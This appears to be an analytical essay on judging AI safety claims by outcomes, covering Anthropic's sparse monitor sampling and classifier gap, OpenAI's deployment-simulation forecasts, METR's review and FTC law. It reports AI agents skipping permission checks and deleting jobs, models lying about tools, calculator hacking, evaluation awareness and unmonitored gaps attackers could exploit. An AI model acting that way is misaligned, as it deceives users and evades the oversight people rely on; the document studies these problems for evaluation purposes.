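Some information about q is public for Anthropic's internal use of its models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on that document, lists the share of traffic that the company's AI monitors examine. One monitor examines all the traffic it is meant to read from common agent tools. Another examines 25% of the more consequential actions by coding agents and 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models use tools. According to the blogger, all the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating came from the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

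If a monitor examines a random 0.2% of transcripts, then by the rule of three a fault must appear in about 1,500 transcripts (3/0.002) for a 95% chance that the monitor examines even one that contains it. The monitor must then recognise the fault. A model that attacks a real website once or twice will almost certainly escape notice.

Several of Anthropic's problems were discovered in other ways. One incident in April 2026 went undetected for roughly three months, until the review prompted by events at OpenAI, according to a letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress. The blogger describes another case, in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computer cluster. It started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Nobody was monitoring these agents, and staff discovered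 them only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to check this against.

The developer can estimate q by planting faults for the monitor to find. If it inserts 60 harmful episodes and the monitor flags them all, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 5% on the miss rate, which would justify a q of 0.95 for faults like those. With only 20 episodes, all flagged, the upper bound rises to 14%. The planted episodes must also resemble the failures that worry the evaluator. A METR employee who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring in early 2026 found several new ways around it, some of which the company has since closed.

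A lack of reported attacks is better evidence of safety when many people have a motive to attack. Anthropic makes this kind of argument about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. It considers whether an attacker could hijack agents that are exempt from its classifiers and use them to develop biological weapons. The blogger reports Anthropic's reply that thieves would already have a strong financial motive to hijack agents for ordinary computing work, which should be easier, and that nobody is known to have done so on a significant scale. A small theft might go unnoticed, but a large one would probably show up in the victim's bill. The argument is much weaker for an attacker who needs only one agent for a few weeks.

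### Eleven months without filters

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers had a gap that also prevented its own discovery. According to The Next Web, contractors on the company's human feedback platforms, who talk with models and rate their answers, exchanged about 133 million messages and replies with the models in that time. Most of the contractors could talk to the models about anything they liked.

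When Anthropic wrote its February 2026 report, the classifiers' records could not have contained a warning from these platforms, because logging was off too. For this source of evidence q was zero, so nine months without a warning did not change the probability of misuse. The February report listed the classifiers among the company's protections, along with "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions". Tens of thousands of people effectively had an exemption, and outside vendors had vetted them. Anthropic has since said that many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it plans for. Someone who wanted unfiltered access could probably have got a job at one of them, particularly as a red-teamer, whose work is to provoke harmful answers.

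Collman, Rogero and Brewer had criticized a similar blind spot in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, their review of five companies' safety policies. They argue that developers leave out scenarios in which safeguards fail silently, and that the policies should estimate the chance of failing to detect a danger. The February rating would have been easier to defend if Anthropic had published even a rough estimate of that chance.

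After finding the gap, Anthropic went back to the transcripts. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors and its own staff had written on the platforms and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | The Next Web mentions no further review |
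| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. The blogger explains that length matters because a would-be weapon-maker would need help over many weeks.

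This search is much better evidence than the silence that preceded it, because it could have found something. It is weakest on the red-teaming transcripts. By the rule of three, 30 clean transcripts are compatible with a rate of up to 10%, so nearly 40 of the 378 could have been concerning. An attacker hired as a red-teamer would also have been best hidden in those transcripts. Reading the other 348 would have taken a few people a few days. The search would also have missed anything that Sonnet 5 failed to flag, and outsiders don't know how often that happens either.

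Anthropic searched for misuse and found none, but it still raised its February rating from "very low" to "low" because it had learned that one of its protections was missing. The rating describes how likely a catastrophe was, given the protections that were actually in place.

Some invented figures show how the two findings combine. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 if the filters cover everyone and 1 in 1,000 if there is a large gap. An evaluator who believes in February that there is a 5% chance of a gap will put the overall chance of a catastrophe at about 1 in 17,000. Discovering the gap raises it to 1 in 1,000. If the clean search then halves this, the result is 1 in 2,000, still more than eight times the February figure.

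The discovery also affects what evaluators should believe about Anthropic's other safeguards. The company says it now sees "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Mowshowitz thinks it is right to worry about this, since such mistakes often last a long time and affect enormous numbers of conversations. He points to another recurring fault that the same report describes, in which models' written reasoning leaks into the process that rewards them during training. Anthropic tries to prevent this because a model that is graded on its reasoning may learn to disguise it. Several times the company believed it had removed almost all the leaks, and then found more. For Claude Mythos Preview, the reasoning leaked in an estimated 5.1% of training episodes.

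Evaluators can give a company little credit for reporting no faults unless it has shown that it would notice one. Otherwise, a critic could say that Anthropic is being punished for looking, since a company that never searched for the gap would still have a "very low" rating. Anthropic says it disclosed the failures partly so that other developers would check for the same problem. According to The Next Web, no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, and evaluators have to apply the same formula to that silence.

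### Models that recognise a test

The rule of three assumes that a model behaves the same in tests as in use, but evaluation awareness can make this false. If the chatbot recognised 90% of its test conversations as tests and always behaved well in them, only 50 of its 500 clean conversations would show how it behaves when it thinks a conversation is real. The bound for such conversations would then be 6% instead of 0.6%. If it recognised every test, the 500 conversations would give no bound for them.

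Running more tests may not help. As Kaur points out, if a model adopts a single strategy once it detects that it is being tested, all its later answers depend on that one choice. Ten thousand clean conversations may then be little better evidence than a hundred. It is better to make the tests harder to recognise, or to sample conversations from ordinary use.

In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. The company argues that this only partly undermines its alignment assessments. Mowshowitz replies that it undermines them much more if the model is dangerous. He has a point, because a dangerous model has a reason to behave better when it recognises a test, while a harmless one behaves much the same either way.

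A model can also mistake reality for a test. The letter from Casar's office quotes Anthropic's account of an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, but "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". This incident is a reason to give more weight to misbehaviour in artificial settings, which testers sometimes discount because the model probably knew that nothing was at stake.

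### Precautions that leave no harm to observe

Suppose a developer installs a filter against biological weapons and a year passes without an attack. Supporters will say the filter worked, and critics will say nobody was going to attack. Either explanation would lead to a quiet year, so the lack of an attack can't show which is right. Developers can have trouble defending even an excellent precaution, because the better it works, the less harm they can point to.

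The eleven-month gap does not show that the filter is unnecessary, even though about 50,000 contractors had access without it and the search found no clear misuse. Even if the search would have caught every misuser, the rule of three allows a rate of up to 3 in 50,000, which would be 6,000 people among 100 million ordinary users. The contractors also differed from ordinary users, because their employers knew who they were and few of them are likely to have known that the filter was off.

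Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos 5 raises a similar question. Tests before release suggested that the model was much better at hacking than earlier models, so the company limited it to invited organisations and gave the public Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights and broader filters. If no wave of attacks follows, the restriction may have prevented one or may have been needless. The blogger thinks equally capable models, such as GLM 5.3, are already available without such limits. If so, what people do with those models is better evidence of the restriction's value than anything that happens with Mythos 5. Evaluators would still need to check that the models are comparable and that attackers who use them would be noticed.

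For less dangerous harms, a developer can test a safeguard by removing it, for example by switching off a spam filter for a random 1% of users and comparing their complaints with everyone else's. Nobody could justify doing this with a bioweapon filter, but the developer can still record what the filter blocks. Suppose it blocks 300 detailed requests for help in a year, and specialists judge that 20 came from people who seemed serious and would otherwise have received useful answers. The filter has then evidently done something, even though no attack took place. A record of no serious attempts would support the critics, provided the logging was on.

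## A test of registered forecasts on GPT-5.4

Ordinary conversations are a better guide to how often a chatbot misbehaves than prompts written as tests, but a developer has no such conversations with a model it hasn't released. OpenAI therefore replays conversations that people had with the previous model, a method that Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They used it to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT, registered the forecasts, and then compared them with what the model did.

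### From old conversations to a forecast

1. The developer draws a random sample of recent conversations with the old model. It cuts each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer isn't yet tracking.
4. Graders, which are language models with fixed written instructions, decide whether each reply contains a given kind of misbehaviour. The rate they find is the forecast.
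5. After release, the same graders label real conversations with the new model, and the developer compares the two rates.

If the new model writes 100,000 replies and the grader marks 25 as hateful, the forecast is 25 hateful replies per 100,000.

The study tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a web search. To measure the outcome, the team graded about 700,000 user conversations with GPT-5.4 from 12 to 26 March 2026. It used only chats from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, coding agents, other companies' software built on the model, and chats with attached files, so the results provide little evidence about those uses.

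Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison consistent, but any misbehaviour they miss is left out of both the forecast and the measured rate. The two can therefore match closely even when both are too low.

### Three hypotheses and a scoring rule

The team registered three hypotheses:

- The simulation predicts misbehaviour rates better than assuming that nothing has changed since the previous model, GPT-5.2.
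- It also predicts them better than OpenAI's older tests, which use real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave.
- No new type of misaligned behaviour occurs in ChatGPT at a rate of about 3 in 100,000 or more.

The older tests are deliberately difficult, so models fail them much more often than they fail in ordinary use. To turn test results into forecasts, the team compared three earlier models' results with their real misbehaviour rates and fitted a line for each category. It could do this for only nine categories, all of them types of disallowed content.

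The registered scoring rule penalises a forecast according to how improbable it made the actual result. For rare behaviours, the difference between the penalties for two forecasts, a and b, is approximately

(a − b) + r × ln(b / a)

where r is the rate that occurred and all three rates are per 100,000 replies. A negative result means that a was the better forecast. For example, GPT-5.2 had lied about its tools in 65 replies per 100,000. The simulation predicted 198.2 for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 206.8. The formula gives (198.2 − 65) + 206.8 × ln(65 / 198.2), or about −97, so the simulation beat the assumption of no change by 97 points.

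The rule gives much more weight to common behaviours than to rare ones. The simulation's forecast was also closer on extremism, but this added only about 1.4 points to its score because extremist replies are so rare. An evaluator who cares most about rare and dangerous behaviour might have chosen a different rule.

The team averaged these differences across categories and tested whether the average could be due to chance. With nine categories, there are 512 ways to choose which differences count for the simulation and which count against it. The p-value is the share of those 512 ways that produce an average at least as favorable to the simulation as the actual one.

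### How the forecasts did

The table shows some of the forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
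| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation did not beat the assumption of no change. It scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Three behaviours largely determined that average. The simulation gained 97 points on lying about tools, but lost about 100 on fabricated facts and 57 on calculator hacking. All eleven kinds of disallowed content together changed the total by less than one point. Averaging the errors as ratios gives rare behaviours equal weight and produces almost a tie. The simulation's forecasts were then typically off by a factor of about 1.75, and the assumption of no change by about 1.8.

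Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, across three releases. A forecast of no change can also correlate well with actual rates, because behaviours that are common in one model are usually common in the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast of no change.

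The simulation did better against the older tests, with more accurate forecasts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). About three quarters of its net advantage came from two categories, sexual content and non-violent crime. For non-violent crime, the forecast from the older tests was 0.7 violations per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 11.4. A line fitted to three earlier models can easily be this far off, so the older tests were not a very demanding comparison.

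The simulation was best at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Across the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, a rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the older tests in 7 (54%). Only four of these cases concern GPT-5.4, and the team made the other nine predictions retrospectively. Three of the older tests' six errors were on extremism, where they found no unsafe answers from any of the models and so predicted no change. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in nine of the ten remaining cases and the older tests in seven.

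A developer can't know before release which rates will change this much. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation got the direction right eight times and the older tests did so nine times. The simulation is useful for noticing large changes, but a small predicted rise or fall is almost no help in predicting what will happen.

The audit of real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new type of misaligned behaviour, as the third hypothesis predicted. But this result relies on the assumption that the audit would catch any such behaviour that appeared at least ten times in the sample. The main evidence for this assumption is a single behaviour, calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team showed afterwards that auditing a simulation would have revealed it before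 release. Calculator hacking was fairly common in GPT-5.1, so it is weak evidence that the audit would catch rarer behaviours.

Calculator hacking was also the simulation's worst failure. The team forecast that it would almost disappear in GPT-5.4, but it more than tripled, to 21 times the predicted rate. To find out why, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 and compared the result with real use. The same model was answering the same kinds of messages, so any gap had to come mainly from the simulation. Most of the largest errors did come from the simulation, and without them the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

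The team suspects that the error arose because the simulation generated replies through a different system from the one ChatGPT used, and says it has since fixed the mismatch. This explanation is plausible, but the team arrived at it after seeing the error, so an improvement in later forecasts would be better evidence for it.

### March, April and the corrected version

The results above come from the last of three versions of the analysis. The team filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, keeping the same categories, hypotheses and scoring rule. It looked at the outcomes on 21 April and afterwards discovered two mistakes in the figures it was comparing the forecasts with. One was a programming error that had made the older tests look worse. The other was a typing error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated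 facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Williams and colleagues give the results for each version:

| Version | Against assuming no change | Against the older tests |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March forecasts | Better in 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | Better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| 20 April forecasts | Better in 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | Better in 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| 20 April forecasts, mistakes corrected | Better in 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | Better in 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

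Which version deserves credit depends on what an evaluator wants to know. Only the March forecasts test how well OpenAI could predict GPT-5.4's behaviour around the time of release, and they didn't clearly beat either rival. The paper doesn't show how the March forecasts would have done against the corrected figures.

The April forecasts are a fair test of the improved method if nobody on the team had learned how GPT-5.4 was behaving during its first six weeks in use. Readers have to trust the team on this, because a registry can prove when the forecasts were filed but not what the team had seen by then. The corrected figures are the right ones to score the forecasts against, since beating a mistyped number would not show that the forecasts were good. But the team made the corrections after seeing the outcomes, so it says the final p-value of 0.047 shouldn't count as confirmation.

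Both corrections made the method look worse. The team published them alongside the April result, which would have made a much more impressive paper on its own. This is good evidence of the team's honesty. Readers can see what changed only because the team had registered the earlier versions.

The paper says the March filing came before GPT-5.4's release, but Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work*, reported the release on 5 March. The team's schedule is consistent with that date, because the measurement period was due to start seven days after release and started on 12 March. The first forecasts therefore seem to have been filed a day late. The delay can hardly have affected the forecasts, since the period they covered hadn't begun, but a registry's main purpose is to establish whether the forecast or the event came first.

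### The forecasts in the system card

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), dated 5 March, is a better record of what the company expected at release. It included, as a pilot, simulated rates for the eleven kinds of disallowed content. These rates implied that hateful replies would fall from 27 to 20 per 100,000 and sexual content involving minors from 7 to 5. In the later study, both rose, hateful replies from 18 to 39 and sexual content involving minors from 7 to 12.

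The card's figures gave the right direction of change for only 4 of the 11 categories, and the real rate was higher than the forecast in 10. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI changed its simulation between the two documents, and they give somewhat different rates for GPT-5.2. But it suggests that the improvements made after release contributed a lot to the study's success at predicting direction.

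OpenAI concluded in the card that the release was "unlikely to produce very significant increases" in disallowed or misaligned behaviour. Five of the 20 behaviours then more than doubled, including extremism, hate and lying about tools. All five remained rare, and the most common, lying about tools, occurred in about 1 reply in 480. The card doesn't define "very significant", so nobody can score the claim. If OpenAI had registered a forecast that no category would more than double, readers could have scored it and found it wrong.

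### Whether the model could tell it was a simulation

Replaying real conversations may also reduce evaluation awareness, which Williams and colleagues measured in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation looked like a test or like real use. They searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for what they call metagaming, which is any reasoning about how people might grade or monitor it.

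| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

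The simulation has a large advantage over the older tests on the first measure. Its conversations look almost the same as real ones, whereas the older tests are nearly always recognisable as tests, often because of their format. For example, some questions are written in the style of an exam.

This was an easy case for the simulation, however, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. Before a release, the new model has to continue conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and it might notice that they don't sound like its own. The two measures based on written reasoning also miss any suspicion that the model doesn't write down.

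### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Only the developer has recent conversations with its own models, but outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to have their chats published in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI wrote that there was "little reason to assume this would work", because people now use chatbots differently.

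The team replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three newer models. The forecasts from these replays were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. In 64% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts were right about which would misbehave more often, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. For misaligned behaviour, hiding the reasoning from the graders raised the average error from 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

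An outside group could therefore publish its own rough forecast on the day of a release, but it couldn't score the forecast without the developer's help, because only the developer can measure what happens in real use. In the GPT-5.4 study, OpenAI made the forecasts, held the data, ran the graders and calculated the scores. An auditor with access to a sample of real conversations could check the most important of these steps.

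### Later system cards

OpenAI also published simulated forecasts for GPT-5.5, but hasn't fairly scored them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company had since changed its simulation so much that the forecasts were no longer comparable with real rates. It also says OpenAI will make such checks a priority in future. The changes may well have been improvements, but they also left the forecasts without a fair test. A registry could prevent this by requiring the developer to keep the old measurement system running until it had scored the forecast.

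For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, OpenAI compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of GPT-5.5, so that errors common to both would partly cancel out. It predicted 40% more disallowed sexual content, roughly 30% fewer false claims to have finished a task, and little change in disallowed content overall. OpenAI also reports that simulating GPT-5.5 on its own conversations now gives rates close to the real ones, with a median error of a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. This suggests that the simulation has become more realistic, but it doesn't test a forecast of a new model. In *GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz welcomed the shift in emphasis from difficult prompts to real use, since he cares more about how often bad outputs occur in practice than about whether someone can provoke them.

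OpenAI has extended the method to coding agents, which are harder to simulate because they edit files and run commands. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI uses another language model to simulate the responses of the files, programs and websites the agent uses. When the simulating model could consult a copy of the original code and records of earlier responses, a model asked to tell the real session from a simulated one did no better than chance.

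One of these forecasts has some support from real use. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take serious unauthorised actions, such as deleting data without permission, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when its staff used the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI treats both results mainly as evidence about use by its own staff, because customers use the models differently.

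### From one release to the next

Deployment simulation turns one model's outcome evidence into release evidence for the next. OpenAI used conversations showing how GPT-5.2 behaved in use to forecast GPT-5.4's behavior, and later used conversations with GPT-5.5 to forecast GPT-5.6's. Monitoring a model after release is therefore worthwhile even if nobody intends to revisit the original safety claim. A company releasing its first chatbot has no such conversations and would have to start with a public dataset like WildChat.

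The old conversations also need to be recent. In the earlier GPT-5 models, the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week than from one model to the next. Some of this variation was probably due to OpenAI adjusting its models' instructions after release. A forecast that scores well in a model's third week could therefore score poorly in its tenth.

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method can't be expected to measure failures that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The company still relies on deliberate attacks and specialised tests for those dangers. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where trouble is likely, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling, but this works only if the old conversations contain the relevant kind of situation.

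Conversations with an old model may not show how people will use a new one that can do things the old one couldn't. GPT-5.6 Sol could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended computer systems by itself. GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many such systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. People who had used only Sol had little reason to ask for that, so replaying their conversations reveals little about what they will ask Astra to do.

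## Whether later confirmation can make up for missing evidence

Evaluators also use outcomes to reassess claims developers have already made. In May 2026, METR published a review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models. METR agreed with the rating but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it, and said it would likely have disagreed if it had only that evidence to go on. METR based its agreement on its own tests of the model and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field of science.

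An evaluator has to decide whether the later evidence makes the February claim a good one.

### A survey of sixteen staff

Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate AI research fully. The company's automated tests could no longer show this. In one set, the model had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks. In another it scored 0.613, and Anthropic could rule out the ability of an entry-level researcher only for scores below 0.6. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 technical staff whether better supporting software and tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

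Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met this threshold. METR saw the questions and found the result much less informative than it sounds. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1%. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage.

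Five of the 16 did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR objected that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. This can correct answers that overstate the risk but not those that understate it. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never answered the question directly, so the accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing answer.

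METR graded the report's main claims separately for the rigour of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information, and whether METR agreed:

| Claim | Rigour | Information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
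| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |

METR accepted the premise and the conclusion but wasn't sure that the conclusion followed from the premise. AI systems might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the research direction. That would fall short of full automation, but progress could still become dangerously fast.

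These grades come from an updated review that accounted for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. In its original review, METR also found a significant issue with the information, because Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no". Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the reviews but didn't, and it made no redactions.

The grades probably understate how weak the published evidence was. METR calls an issue "critical" only if it makes METR significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion. Later evidence had already convinced METR of that conclusion, so METR gave no issue this grade. METR says that without the later evidence, it would likely have asked for much more information and called some issues critical if the answers hadn't been good enough.

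This also means nobody knows how well Anthropic could have defended the claim in February. The company did give METR some unpublished evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it. METR found this helpful but still needed evidence from outside the company. Because outside evidence was available by then, METR had less reason to find out what else Anthropic knew at release.

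### Two probabilities

Later evidence can change P(claim | all evidence), but it can't change P(claim | release evidence). Suppose a developer says it is 95% sure that its monitoring catches at least nine out of ten unauthorised actions by its coding agents. The release evidence makes this only 60% probable. Six months later an outside team tests the monitor. An adequate monitor would pass the test 95% of the time and an inadequate one 7.5% of the time. The monitor passes, so:

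P(claim | release evidence and pass) = (0.60 × 0.95) / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.075) = 0.95

The developer now has as much support as it claimed to have at release.

If 100 developers make this claim on equally strong evidence, about 60 of them have adequate monitors, and 57 of those pass the later test. Of the 40 inadequate monitors, three pass. The evaluator can then be 95% sure that any monitor that passed is adequate, since 57 of those 60 are. But the 40 developers whose monitors failed had made the same claim on equally good evidence. If the evaluator gives full credit to the 60 that passed, customers may overestimate how often developers who say "95%" on such evidence are right, which is only about 60% of the time.

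The developer can't count on favourable evidence arriving later, either. If its monitor fails the test, the probability that it is adequate falls to 7.5%. Before the test, the probability of a pass is 60% and of a failure 40%, so the average probability of adequacy after the test is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.075 = 0.60, the same as before the test. In general, if a developer expects future evidence to raise the probability of its claim on average, it should already have raised that probability.

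Anthropic might have been able to arrange tests like METR's tests of Opus 4.6 before release. Even if developers should answer for bad news that an easy test would have revealed, it doesn't follow that they should get credit for good news they could have found the same way. They answer for skipped tests because they have invited people to rely on a check they never made. That is still true if the check would have gone well, just as Clifford's shipowner is guilty even when his ship is sound.

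Later evidence may also confirm a conclusion while weakening the argument for it. Anthropic's February report estimated, with low confidence, that progress had been "relatively steady over the last year or so". The doubling that METR reported in November casts doubt on this. However, Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the doubling estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Most of the data also come from after February, so they don't show that Anthropic misread the evidence it had then.

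They do support METR's objection that AI could considerably speed up research before it replaced researchers. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. An evaluator who asked only whether the February rating had held up would have missed a weakness in its reasoning that matters more as the models improve.

### When later work changes the meaning of an old test

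Later evidence generally leaves the release evidence as it was. The exception is when researchers discover that the original test was better or worse than anyone knew, which changes what its result meant.

Suppose a model passes an alignment test before release. The evaluator starts out 50% sure that the model is safe and knows that safe models pass the test 90% of the time. Nobody has measured how often unsafe models pass, but the best available guess is 60%. The pass therefore raises the probability that the model is safe to only 60%:

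0.50 × 0.90 / (0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.60) = 0.60

A year later, researchers train 200 models with known faults and find that only 10 pass the test. If the model's possible faults are like those, the evaluator can replace the guess that 60% of faulty models would pass with 5%. The original pass then makes it about 95% probable that the model is safe, even though nobody has tested it again. If 170 of the faulty models had passed, the probability would have fallen to 51%, and the original pass would have been almost no evidence of safety.

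Opus 4.6's score of 0.613 may be a real example. The test's designer had chosen the 0.6 threshold by judgement. When the model exceeded it, the result counted against Anthropic's claim, or at least prevented the company from using the test to support it. If the model can't do an entry-level researcher's job, the threshold was too low and the score was less worrying than it looked. Later evidence was more worrying in the case of Anthropic's February rating for known chemical and biological weapons, which the company revised because it learned that its protections had a gap its records could not have revealed.

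METR's doubts about the staff survey also concerned the quality of an instrument, but they didn't depend on later discoveries. METR's earlier randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's estimates of AI's effect on their own work. The research it cited was from July 2025, seven months before Anthropic's report, so an evaluator can count that research as part of the release evidence.

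It is harder to decide whether a later study of the test vindicates the developer as well as its claim. The developer had the test result at release, and the result was in fact strong evidence, so a reliabilist might say that the claim was justified all along. But the developer was like someone reading a thermometer that nobody had calibrated. The reading was accurate, yet it gave no good reason for 95% confidence until somebody checked the thermometer.

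How much credit a developer deserves when its claim is later confirmed depends on why it trusted the test. Suppose it explained at release that dangerous goals leave traces in a model's reasoning and that the test was designed to find them, but critics replied that a model could easily hide those traces. If the later study shows that the traces are hard to hide, it supports the developer's reasoning as well as its conclusion. This is some evidence that the developer understood the problem better than its critics, and an evaluator should give it credit. If the developer gave no reason for trusting the test, it was merely lucky to have chosen a good one. An evaluator can tell these cases apart only if the developer wrote down its reasons at the time.

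### American advertising law

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) distinguishes between a claim's truth and the evidence for it. Under its policy statement (FTC, 1984), a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective advertising claim before publishing it. A company that says "tests prove" something must already have tests that prove it. If the advertisement doesn't indicate how much evidence there is, the FTC considers factors such as the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts consider reasonable to decide how much is needed.

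The FTC reasons that customers who read an objective claim assume the company has evidence for it, and would rely on the claim less if they knew otherwise. A company that advertises a filter as effective therefore tells customers both that the filter works and that the company has good grounds for thinking so. A later test can show that the filter worked all along, but it can't supply grounds the company lacked when it made the claim.

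The FTC may consider later evidence for three purposes:

- **Whether to bring a case.** If later evidence proves that a claim is true, the FTC often thinks it inappropriate to prosecute, especially when it has other cases to pursue.
- **Whether the company's original evidence was adequate.** The later evidence must shed light on what the company already had. It can't serve as an entirely new justification.
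- **What order to impose.** The FTC may choose a narrower order if later evidence suggests that the claim was true.

The rule about original evidence allows for later discoveries about the quality of a test. The study of 200 faulty models would probably qualify, because it helps to show how much the original pass was worth as evidence. A fresh test of the released model looks more like new justification. These limits apply only when the FTC accuses a company of lacking evidence. If it accuses the company of making a false claim, the date of the evidence doesn't matter.

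In 2025, the FTC applied the requirement to Workado, an AI company that advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims*, independent testing found the tool 53% accurate on general-purpose content. The FTC alleged that Workado claimed to have developed the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but that its model could effectively classify only academic writing.

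Fisher Phillips' *Government Puts AI Companies on Notice About Boastful Advertising* reports that the FTC approved the final order against Workado on 28 August. Workado may not make a claim about how well its detectors work unless the claim isn't misleading and the company has competent and reliable evidence for it "at the time it is made". It must also keep that evidence and file compliance reports for several years.

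Workado's claim was apparently false as well as unsupported, so the case doesn't show how the FTC would treat an unsupported claim that turned out to be true. But if Workado advertised a new detector as 98% accurate without testing it, the company would break the FTC's order even if a test six months later confirmed the figure.

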